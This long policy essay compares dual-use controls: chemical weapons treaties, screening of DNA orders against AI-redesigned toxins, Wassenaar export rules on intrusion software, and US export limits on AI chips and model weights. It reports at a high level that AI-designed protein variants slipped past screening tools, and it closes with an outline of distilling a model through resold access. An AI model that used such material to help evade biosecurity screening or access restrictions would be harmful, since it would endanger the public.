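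*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug design, points out that nobody made or tested any of these molecules. According to the review, the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a model, but did not establish whether the molecules are poisonous. Anyone who wanted to use one as a poison would still have to make it, which is difficult and dangerous. But a committee that took 20 months to agree on one family of nerve agents cannot review 40,000 candidates. The purpose criterion makes such a review unnecessary, because it would cover any of the molecules that somebody made for use as a weapon.

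Companies that make DNA to order depend on lists much more. A biologist who wants a protein sends the company a genetic sequence that encodes it and receives the DNA within days. Ricin is a protein and viruses are built from genetic instructions, so most large suppliers use software to compare each order with known toxins and pathogens. This works well for what is on the lists. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts et al., 2025) reports a blind test of several screening tools, in which every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous sequences.

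A Microsoft-led group then tested the tools on harmful proteins redesigned by AI and published the results in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). The group started with 72 proteins and generated tens of thousands of variants. These had different sequences but similar predicted shapes, so they might work in the same way as the originals. The tools caught nearly all the originals but missed many of the variants. Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, reports that one tool flagged only about 23% of the variants, and that in some cases no ricin variants were flagged.

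The software makers then updated their tools. Ticong reports an average detection rate of 72% after the update, while *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, the earlier preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports 97%. The 97% figure covers only the variants that computer predictions rated as more likely to work, the ones that matter most. The group made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed 3% would have been harmful.

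Bruce Wittmann, who built the test, recalled in a Microsoft Research podcast that the major screening platforms had patched the original flaw within a week or two, so a private database is evidently much easier to update than a treaty. The group then spent most of two years deciding how much it could safely publish.

How long the patches keep working depends on what AI design tools can produce. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested four patched screening tools on redesigned genes cut into short pieces. Two still detected the pieces reliably at 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), and newer versions of the other two improved. This is reassuring, but the test favoured the screening tools because it included only designs that at least three of the four had already caught whole. The screening tools were worse at detecting pieces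 that were less like natural proteins. Current AI tools seem largely unable to produce working proteins that differ so much from natural ones, but the researchers expect existing screening to fail once AI tools can.

Lists of organisms also produce false alarms. *Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) notes that screening flags harmless genes because they come from regulated germs, and misses dangerous genes from unregulated ones. The paper calls for software that predicts what a protein does, starting with well-understood toxins. For each order, the software would run a narrow check, such as whether it can confidently rule out that the protein attacks the cell's protein-making machinery the way ricin does.

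That would replace a list with a capability threshold. It should catch more redesigned toxins, but a vaccine developer and a terrorist could still order the same sequence for different reasons. "There is no bad protein," Wittmann said on the podcast. So suppliers also check who the customer is and why they want the DNA.

### American rules since the study

DNA screening began as a voluntary industry standard in 2009. The US government issued guidance in 2010 and added a framework in 2024 that tied screening to federal research money. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced that framework with a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main duties. Anyone with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who must screen every order of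 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening software. Laboratory machines that print DNA must block any job that approved software has not cleared. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

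NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, approves of the design but objects that it leaves out privately funded buyers. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole market. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, quotes biosecurity researchers who described indirect pathways around screening. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but warned that a determined buyer could divide an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that scientists can modify a germ without ordering its DNA from anyone.

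The US has moved away from lists in its policy on dual-use research, which concerns experiments that could make a germ more dangerous. Its 2012 policy applied to 15 named germs and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. A new policy of July 2026 seems to cover every pathogen, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute over it. Researchers must identify for themselves any work that might seriously harm people or farming. The policy also bars federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, including those that could help a germ spread or evade the immune system and those that re-create extinct germs such as the 1918 influenza virus.

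This closes the gap for unlisted germs, but scientists now find it harder to tell what the rule covers. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some who favour tighter regulation fear that vague wording will complicate the rules. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict. There is already some sign of over-inclusion. Of 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025 under an earlier order, about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

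None of those tuberculosis researchers wanted a weapon, and under the BWC that would count in their favour. The July policy gives much less weight to purpose because its drafters also worry about accidents. A virus that escapes from a laboratory spreads the same way whatever the scientists intended. The purpose criterion suits deliberate harm, but a government that also fears accidents has to consider what the experiment could produce.

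### Whether the criterion works for general-purpose AI

One strong reason to apply the purpose criterion to AI is that it would distinguish users by what they intend to do, which a capability threshold cannot do. Chemistry students, pharmacists and drug companies could use a model with extensive knowledge of poisons, and only poisoners would be prohibited from using it.

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) covers chemicals, munitions and equipment "specifically designed" for use with those munitions, and a language model is none of these. The CWC also forbids helping anyone make chemical weapons, and its parties must apply the same prohibitions to people under their control. A developer who knowingly helped a poisoner would presumably be breaking the law in most countries, but developers usually don't know when they are helping one.

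Whoever holds chlorine also has the purpose for it, but with a general-purpose model, the developer supplies the ability and millions of users supply the purposes. If a regulator applied the purpose criterion to developers, almost every model would pass, because companies build them to help with thousands of lawful tasks. If it applied the criterion to users, the developer would have to enforce a rule about users' purposes, which it can rarely see.

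The test of types and quantities doesn't work well for AI models either. A customer who orders a tonne of a nerve-agent ingredient has to explain what it is for. But a student and a poisoner can ask a model the same question in the same words, and one answer may be enough for either. Inspection is also harder to apply. An inspector can compare a chemical plant's tanks, deliveries and waste with its declaration, whereas someone running a downloaded model needs only a computer.

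Defenders of the criterion reply that a company can infer purpose from the account, the context and the pattern of use. A verified hospital pharmacist who asks about antidotes differs from a new, anonymous account that asks about one toxin every night for a month and then about ventilation systems. DNA suppliers already make such judgements. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* says that an order shows both what somebody wants and who wants it. Wittmann and colleagues think that judging very short or heavily redesigned sequences reliably would probably require information about the customer and their other orders.

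Checking that a customer has a legitimate reason for an order can be cheap. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a cost of £0.95 per gene-length order, although it also lists cost as a major barrier to wider use.

But an AI company has far more users than a DNA supplier has customers, and very few of them are dangerous. As an invented example, suppose that 10 million people ask a model about biology, 100 of them want a weapon, and the company's software flags 95% of the dangerous users and 1% of the others. It would flag 95 dangerous people and about 100,000 innocent ones, so only about one flagged user in 1,050 would be a real threat. Reviewers could hardly investigate them all, and blocking them all would shut out many students.

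The company could do much better by first listing sensitive topics and checking purpose only for users who ask about them. Suppose 20,000 users do, including 80 of the 100 dangerous ones. The same software would then flag 76 dangerous users and about 200 innocent ones. More than a quarter of the flagged users would be dangerous, and a small team could review the flags. The CWC works in roughly this way, using a list to decide what to examine and then judging each case by its purpose. The purpose check would also be the natural place to offer trusted access, which gives vetted users abilities that are blocked for everyone else.

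The list still misses the 20 dangerous users who never ask about a listed topic. They might ask only ordinary laboratory questions, or spread their questions over several models, and no single company would see the pattern. In the CWC, the purpose criterion covers chemicals the schedules leave out, because investigators can apply it after an attack. A company can also help establish a user's purpose afterwards if it keeps records and cooperates with the police, but by then the user already has the answers.

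This kind of inference also requires the company to run the model itself. Once people can download a model, its developer sees no accounts, context or pattern of use. The developer therefore has to judge before release, when it doesn't know future users' purposes and can mainly test what the model can do.

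## Export controls on hacking tools

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, some forty states keep common lists of arms and dual-use goods. Each member requires its exporters to get a licence before sending a listed item abroad, and decides for itself whether to grant one. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, dates the first lists to 1996 and explains that the members revise them every year by consensus. The wording of these lists matters much more than the wording of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, because exporters can usually sell an unlisted item without a licence, whereas a poison missing from the schedules is still illegal as a weapon.

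In December 2013 the members added "intrusion software" to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. Access Now, a digital rights group, cites FinFisher's and HackingTeam's products as examples of what the drafters had in mind. According to the legal site Just Security, FinFisher's parent company marketed its product to secret police agencies and told them that the product used weaknesses in software updates to install spyware without the device's owner noticing.

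### What the definition covered

Software counted as intrusion software if it met two conditions:

1. Its makers designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's "protective countermeasures".
2. It extracts or changes data, or it changes the "standard execution path" of another program so that the program runs instructions from outside.

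Spyware meets both conditions. So do many exploits, which are short programs that use a flaw in other software to make it follow someone else's instructions.

The list covered systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, along with the technical information needed to develop intrusion software. It did not cover intrusion software itself. A spyware company could therefore send the program that infects a phone across a border without a licence, but needed one for the server from which the police would control it. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, explain that the drafters apparently left intrusion software off the list because people who study malicious software have to send each other samples, and the drafters did not want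 to stop them.

The drafters had therefore seen the dual-use problem and tried to avoid it. They failed because security researchers exchange much more than samples.

### How a bug report became an export

Suppose an American researcher finds a flaw in a web browser made by a Norwegian company, and wants the company to fix it.

1. To prove that the flaw is serious, she writes an exploit that gets past the browser's defences and makes it run her own code. The exploit is intrusion software.
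2. She writes an explanation of how the exploit works, so that the company's engineers can reproduce it. The explanation is technical information for developing intrusion software, which is on the list.
3. She emails it to Norway, which is an export.
4. She therefore needs a licence, and the flaw remains open while she waits for one.

American export rules don't apply to published information, so a researcher could have posted an exploit online, where criminals could also read it, without a licence. She would have needed one to tell only the company that could fix the flaw. Explaining the exploit to a foreign colleague in her own office could also have counted as an export.

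The definition also covered ordinary defensive tools. Bratus and colleagues give the example of Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts the functions of running programs. Companies use it to monitor and repair software, and malware authors use it to attach malicious code. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by changing the operating system's execution path. Some servers have to run all day, so engineers repair their software without stopping it, which requires finding the program's parts in memory. A standard defence randomises the locations of those parts, so finding them arguably "defeats" that defence. The drafters had exempted debuggers and a few other kinds of tool by name, but no short list of products could cover all the harmless uses of these techniques.

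A later note, *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (Bratus, 2015), traces the problem to trying to judge software by its technical properties alone. This approach is attractive because officials don't have to work out anyone's intentions, but it fails for dual-use techniques like these.

Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, meaning roughly software designed to send data out of a device without informed permission from its user or administrator. This is a much better proxy for surveillance because it depends on whether the people involved gave permission. It would cover FinFisher, which must send data to the police to be useful to them, and would leave out Detours and BlackICE. But officials could not always tell from the code whether a program met the definition, since a remote-access program might run with the owner's permission on one computer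 and without it on another.

The controls did some real damage. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a mobile phone hacking contest in Tokyo because of legal uncertainty about Japan's version of the rule. RCE Security, a researcher's blog, describes a student who could not publish his full dissertation because he was unsure what the controls covered.

### The American draft and its repair

The US proposed its own version in May 2015. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to require a licence for exports to every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions. Its draft named penetration-testing products, which security firms use to break into a client's network with the client's consent, and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Officials would normally refuse a licence for anything that supported zero-day exploits, which use flaws the software's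 maker doesn't yet know about.

The Bureau also asked companies whether the rule would harm legitimate research, and acknowledged that it did not know what the impact would be. In response, Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* recounts that Symantec and FireEye, two security companies, called the definition too broad. The Electronic Frontier Foundation complained that the Bureau's attempt to clarify the rule had made it more confusing. Hoffman wrote in SC Media that few issues had ever united researchers, companies and lawmakers so completely.

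The Bureau dropped the draft within months. In 2016 the US government reopened negotiations on the text with the other Wassenaar members, and in December 2017 they agreed on two exemptions. Technical information no longer needs a licence if people exchange it for "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it or analysing it with them, or for "cyber incident response", which means sharing information needed to deal with an attack. The revised text also replaced the vague wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software with "command and control", which describes a spyware server much better.

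The members left the definition of intrusion software almost unchanged but added conditions about who receives the information and why. The original drafters had tried to avoid such conditions.

The US adopted its rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Tightens Export Controls on Items Used in Surveillance of Private Citizens* (2021) announced the rule along with a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which removes the need for a licence in most cases. Whether the exception applies depends on the destination country, whether the buyer is a government, and whether the seller has reason to know that somebody will use the item on computers without their owners' permission. The table compares the final rule with the 2015 draft.

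| Export from the US | Licence under the 2015 draft? | Licence under the 2021 rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of an exploit, sent privately to the foreign company that will fix the flaw | Yes | No |
| Penetration-testing product, sold to a private bank in Saudi Arabia to test its own network | Yes | No |
| The same product, sold to the Saudi interior ministry | Yes | Yes |
| Spyware control server, sold to the Saudi interior ministry | Yes | Yes |

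The bank and the ministry would buy the same product, so no description of the software could give the right answer for both.

Defenders of the control can fairly say that the system worked, because the US never enforced the bad draft, the members fixed the common text in four years, and the researcher in the example can now email Norway without a lawyer. But the fix was incomplete. SecurityWeek reported that people in the industry still complained that the wording was too broad. The law firm DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) describes the licence exception as so dependent on the facts of each sale that it would help with only a narrow subset of exports. An independent researcher may not be able to pay somebody to check those facts, as a large company can.

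### Spyware sold with a licence

The repair dealt with over-inclusion. It did little for the original aim, which was to keep spyware away from repressive governments.

The definition was not to blame for this, since it almost perfectly describes Pegasus, the Israeli company NSO Group's spyware, which can take over a phone without its owner touching anything. Israel is not a Wassenaar member but applies the lists through its own law, so NSO needed export licences, and it received them. Israel approved sales to authoritarian governments including those of Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Azerbaijan and Rwanda, according to a list from Natalia Krapiva of Access Now cited in *Will NSO’s US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026). Italy, which is a member, gave HackingTeam a general export licence and revoked it only in 2016, after leaked files revealed customers in Sudan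 and Ethiopia.

A licence requirement lets a government refuse a sale, but this does little if the government wants the sale to go ahead. The market for these tools is now large. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) counts 435 entities involved in it across 42 countries.

One good counterexample comes from Germany, where prosecutors in 2023 charged four former FinFisher managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. The company was already insolvent by then. The rule let prosecutors charge managers of one of the two companies it was written for, in a country whose government was willing to enforce it.

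### From items to recipients

In November 2021 the US tried an end-user control, a restriction that depends on who receives an item and for what. The Commerce Department put the Israeli spyware companies NSO and Candiru on its Entity List because they had supplied spyware to governments that used it against journalists and activists, among others. American companies need a licence to send technology to a listed company. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) reports that officials review applications with a "presumption of denial".

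The listing restricts what NSO can buy but doesn't stop it from selling Pegasus to anyone. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that the listing had significantly damaged NSO's finances, and Panagiotopoulos puts the company's lobbying bill at $7.6 million or more between 2020 and 2024. Both suggest that Omri Lavie, one of NSO's founders, was playing the listing down when he said that it merely makes American suppliers ask for permission, in an Israeli podcast quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The listing was probably a heavier penalty than anything the Wassenaar text had produced for NSO, which had obtained licences for years.

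NSO was still on the list in March 2026, but by then American investors led by the film producer Robert Simonds were taking it over, and David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, was its chairman. Panagiotopoulos points out that the list applies only to foreign companies, so American ownership could make the listing redundant. That May, *Rep. Summer Lee Demands Answers from Dept. of Commerce* (Office of Rep. Summer Lee, 2026) asked whether federal police might use Pegasus. The US immigration agency had already acknowledged using a rival product, Graphite. A separate court order has barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp users since October 2025, though the judge cut the punitive damages from $167 million to $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*).

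Lists of names also need constant maintenance because companies change their names. Candiru is now called Saito Tech. In September 2026, three members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to list three Indian companies that they accuse of hacking Americans to influence lawsuits. One of them, formerly Appin, is now called Sunkissed Organic Farms, according to SC Media's *US lawmakers ask government to ban 3 hack-for-hire firms* (2026). A rule that would extend restrictions to affiliates of listed companies is on hold until January 2027.

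Choosing recipients by country has a different weakness, as Poland shows. Poland is a democracy and a Wassenaar member, so most licensing officials would have considered it a safe customer. On 1 December 2026, Polish prosecutors announced charges against nine people over the use of Pegasus. The justice minister has said the previous government's targets included relatives of the current prime minister, Donald Tusk. Tusk also alleges that NSO had full access to the intercepted material (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). For years the company has denied that it can see what its customers collect, but if Tusk is right, even an honest customer would have been sharing its wiretaps with the supplier.

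The newest initiative is a set of voluntary industry guidelines under the Pall Mall Process, a diplomatic effort on commercial hacking tools. The US joined Britain and France in backing them in November 2026. Starks (2026) reports in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* that the guidelines recommend risk assessments and continuous checks on who can use a tool, but that Access Now had wanted mandatory kill switches.

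### Whether the repair would work for an AI model

The exemption for bug reports works because who receives a report shows what it is for. The Norwegian company has little use for a report of its own flaw except to fix it, so drafters could exempt every such report without exempting any sale of spyware. It also helped the drafters that some people could describe exactly which harmless activities the text covered, and that the US government consulted them before enforcing anything.

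A model that writes both patches and exploits removes the first of these advantages. Someone who pastes in code and asks for its flaws may have written it or copied it from a public website, since much of the world's most important software is publicly available. Restricting the model to defensive tasks would not help much. Bratus and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that generating an exploit automatically is one of the best ways to prove that a bug needs fixing. Attackers can also study a patch to find the flaw it repairs.

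The US government ran into this problem in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for all customers. SecureWorld's *Mythos 5 Export Ban Signals New Rules for AI Vulnerability Tools* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the evidence behind the order amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Security leaders objected in an open letter, much as they had in 2015. The department withdrew the requirement after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

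That was far quicker than the correction to the Wassenaar rule, but the department removed the control instead of adding an exemption that separates repair from attack. Nationality was also a poor way to choose recipients, because the order excluded Anthropic's own foreign engineers but would have allowed an American criminal access.

The 2021 rule's condition about use without the owner's permission is closer to the harm. A company that runs its own model could apply it, for instance by asking users to prove they control the system they want to test. That would protect a hospital's network better than public code, which an attacker can study without accessing anyone else's computer. The check would not work for a model that anyone can download, because users can run it without going through a company. One such model is the Chinese GLM-5.2, which SecureWorld's *Alert* describes as matching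 Mythos at finding bugs.

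## Export controls on AI chips and model weights

The rule on intrusion software described what the software does, and a lot of harmless software did the same things. For AI chips, the US government used a numerical threshold instead. An exporter can work out from a chip's datasheet whether it needs a licence, without interpreting a phrase like "protective countermeasures".

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the controls on 7 October 2022 to limit China's access to "certain high-end chips used in military applications", as quoted in Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022). Another law firm's summary, *New Export Control Rules Target China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, lists weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses among the stated concerns. But the limits on chips concern only how much arithmetic a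 chip can do and how fast it exchanges data with other chips.

### The 2022 limits and the chips designed to avoid them

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions:

1. Its processing performance was at least 4,800. This is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length (how many binary digits each number in the calculation has).
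2. It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying their speed by the bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. The drafters included the rate at which chips exchange data because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. Officials would normally refuse a licence, according to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

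Nvidia's A100, its leading chip of 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit, and the chip exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. But the controls covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to change only one. For Chinese customers it made the A800, which computes as fast as the A100 but exchanges data at 400 gigabytes per second. It then cut the newer H100's rate from 900 to 400 and called the result the H800.

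The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024. According to its technical report, its engineers coped with the slower connections by reserving 20 of each chip's 132 processing cores for communication and designing the model so that each fragment of text needed data from at most four machines. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about two months. The limit on how fast chips can exchange data therefore made training somewhat less efficient and required a lot of engineering, but did not prevent it.

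### The 2023 formula and the H20

The US closed this gap in October 2023. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Bureau dropped the exchange rate altogether, which was the parameter Nvidia had designed its Chinese chips around. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), relies on two quantities. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

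$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Each of these steps counts as two operations. Datasheets already count them that way, so TPP is simply the datasheet's figure multiplied by the bit length. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score applies. (Datasheets often print a doubled figure that assumes many of the numbers are zero. The rule ignores this doubling.)

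The other quantity is performance density:

$$\text{PD} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{\text{chip area in mm}^2}$$

The area includes only silicon made with modern, three-dimensional transistors. A data-centre chip is on the control list if it fits any row of this table:

| TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

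*BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* explains that the density threshold is meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips into the equivalent of a restricted one. If Nvidia cut an H100 into four equal pieces and sold them separately, each piece would have a quarter of the TPP, which is below 4,800, but also a quarter of the area. Its density would therefore be unchanged and still far above 5.92.

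The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second on 814 mm² of silicon. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the export-control limit of 4,800. Its performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area, is 19.4.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, uses the same silicon with much of its arithmetic disabled. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, about half of 4,800, and its density is 2.9. It misses the third row of the table by 32 points of TPP and the fourth by 0.3 of density, almost certainly by design.

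Nvidia left the rest of the chip alone, or improved it:

| | TPP | Exchange rate (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Licence under 2022 rule? | Licence under 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.35 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.35 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | No | No |

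Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read from its own memory, matters a great deal when people use a finished model, because the chip has to read the model's weights again for every fragment of text it produces. For a model with 70 gigabytes of weights, an H100 can do this at most 3,350 / 70 ≈ 48 times per second, and an H20 at most about 57 times. A single user would therefore get answers about a fifth faster from the H20, even though it has 15% of the H100's TPP.

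This advantage disappears when a chip serves many people at once, because it can then use the weights for all of them each time it reads them, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. With this model, an H20 would reach that point at roughly 37 simultaneous users and an H100 at nearly 300, ignoring the memory that each conversation takes up. So the H20 is much better for running models than its TPP suggests, though it is not always better than the H100. Its strength at running models became more important as developers built reasoning models, which write long passages of working before they answer.

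The 2023 rule also covered chips that few officials had worried about. CSET mentions high-performing gaming chips and weaker data-centre chips that nobody needs for training the most advanced models. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that some gaming chips are excluded, but Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, has a TPP of about 5,300 and needed a licence. Nvidia soon sold a slightly slower version in China. For chips with a TPP below 4,800, whether the rule applies depends on whether the maker "designed or marketed" them for data centres, so the drafters still needed a test of purpose alongside the numerical thresholds.

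Total processing performance (TPP) is also a weak indicator of a chip's usefulness for developing weapons of mass destruction. The US designed the nuclear warheads in its arsenal before its last test in 1992. The fastest supercomputer on the first TOP500 ranking, in 1993, performed about 60 billion operations per second at the 64-bit precision that physicists use for warhead design. An H20, which is below every limit in the 2023 rule, performs about a trillion.

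A defender could reply that the controls were never aimed at particular weapons. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that the US should keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) likewise describes the controls as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for military and civilian AI. TPP is a reasonable proxy for that computing power. On this account, however, the rule restricts a whole country's AI industry. Military use is still the reason for the restriction, but the threshold is no longer meant to detect it.

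### Licences, smuggling and rented chips

The US has since reversed its policy on the H20 more than once. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, along with any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

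In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The H200 is an H100 with faster memory, so its TPP is also 15,832, nearly seven times that of the H20. A rule in January 2026 replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. This covers the H200 but not Nvidia's later B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000. The rule also limits Nvidia's sales of a chip to China relative to its American sales of the same chip. By late February, Nvidia had earned nothing from these licences and didn't know whether China would let the chips in.

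The formula now includes memory bandwidth, which corrects the flaw the H20 exposed. But the H200 was no less useful to an army in 2026 than in 2023. Officials can use a numerical threshold to identify which chips to review, while whether they allow sales depends on trade policy and on what the government thinks China can already make itself.

Some restricted chips reach China without a licence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. Huang had not acknowledged the smuggling before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

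That establishes that chips are smuggled, but not how many. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Even the low end would be nearly five times the number DeepSeek used to train V3.

Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports of developers remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). These chips do not cross the Chinese border, so a rule about shipments does not obviously apply.

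Two weeks before the hearing, the US had extended its controls to these arrangements. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as aligning remote access with the limits on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Linked data centres count as one. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

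The new limit is equivalent to 757 H100s, since one more would bring the total to 12,000,656. DeepSeek's cluster was nearly three times that size. If a Chinese company rented 757 chips and used them as efficiently as DeepSeek did, it could repeat the V3 training run in about five months instead of two. So the rule would slow a company trying to train a model like V3, and it would be a much bigger obstacle to one that needed tens of thousands of chips.

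### The control on model weights

Anyone with a copy of a trained model's weights can run the model without repeating the training. In January 2025, the Biden administration therefore extended the controls to weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips. The rule covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the threshold in the EU AI Act. Sending such weights to most countries would have required a licence.

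The rule excluded models whose weights were already public, because nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have downloaded. It also excluded closed models weaker than the best public one, even if they were trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, so the effective limit would have risen as public models improved. This was a sensible way to limit over-inclusion, since there is little point in restricting a model that is worse than one freely available.

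The bigger problem was that the limit missed models it should have covered. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per training token for each parameter the model uses. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a thirtieth of the limit. An American company with a similar closed model could have exported the weights to any country.

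The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights never took effect in practice. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that the Bureau did not formally remove most of it, including the entry for model weights, until November 2026.

In June 2026, a US order restricted two models by name, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to switch them off. The letter to the company required an individual licence before any foreigner anywhere could have access, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, which cites a copy obtained by Bloomberg. The letter cited a law on civilian technology that rival militaries could use for intelligence, but gave no reason why these models needed the restriction.

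A senior official later said the government imposed the controls because Anthropic had reacted badly when officials raised concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Egan, a former government lawyer, called the controls "unprecedented" (2026, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*). A compute threshold can miss the models the government wants to control. An order that names those models avoids this problem, but other developers cannot tell from it when their own models will need a licence.

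### Using a model without its weights

The 2025 rule would not have stopped someone in Beijing from using an American model over the internet, because the weights stay on the company's computers and only the answers are sent abroad. American developers restrict such access themselves. OpenAI blocks its API in China, and Anthropic also refuses companies with majority Chinese ownership. A determined customer can get around these restrictions with a foreign account or through a reseller.

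With enough answers, a developer can also copy some of the model's ability. In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one:

1. They write a large set of questions and send them to the stronger model.
2. They collect the answers, including any reasoning that the model shows, and discard the bad ones.
3. They train their own model to produce similar answers.

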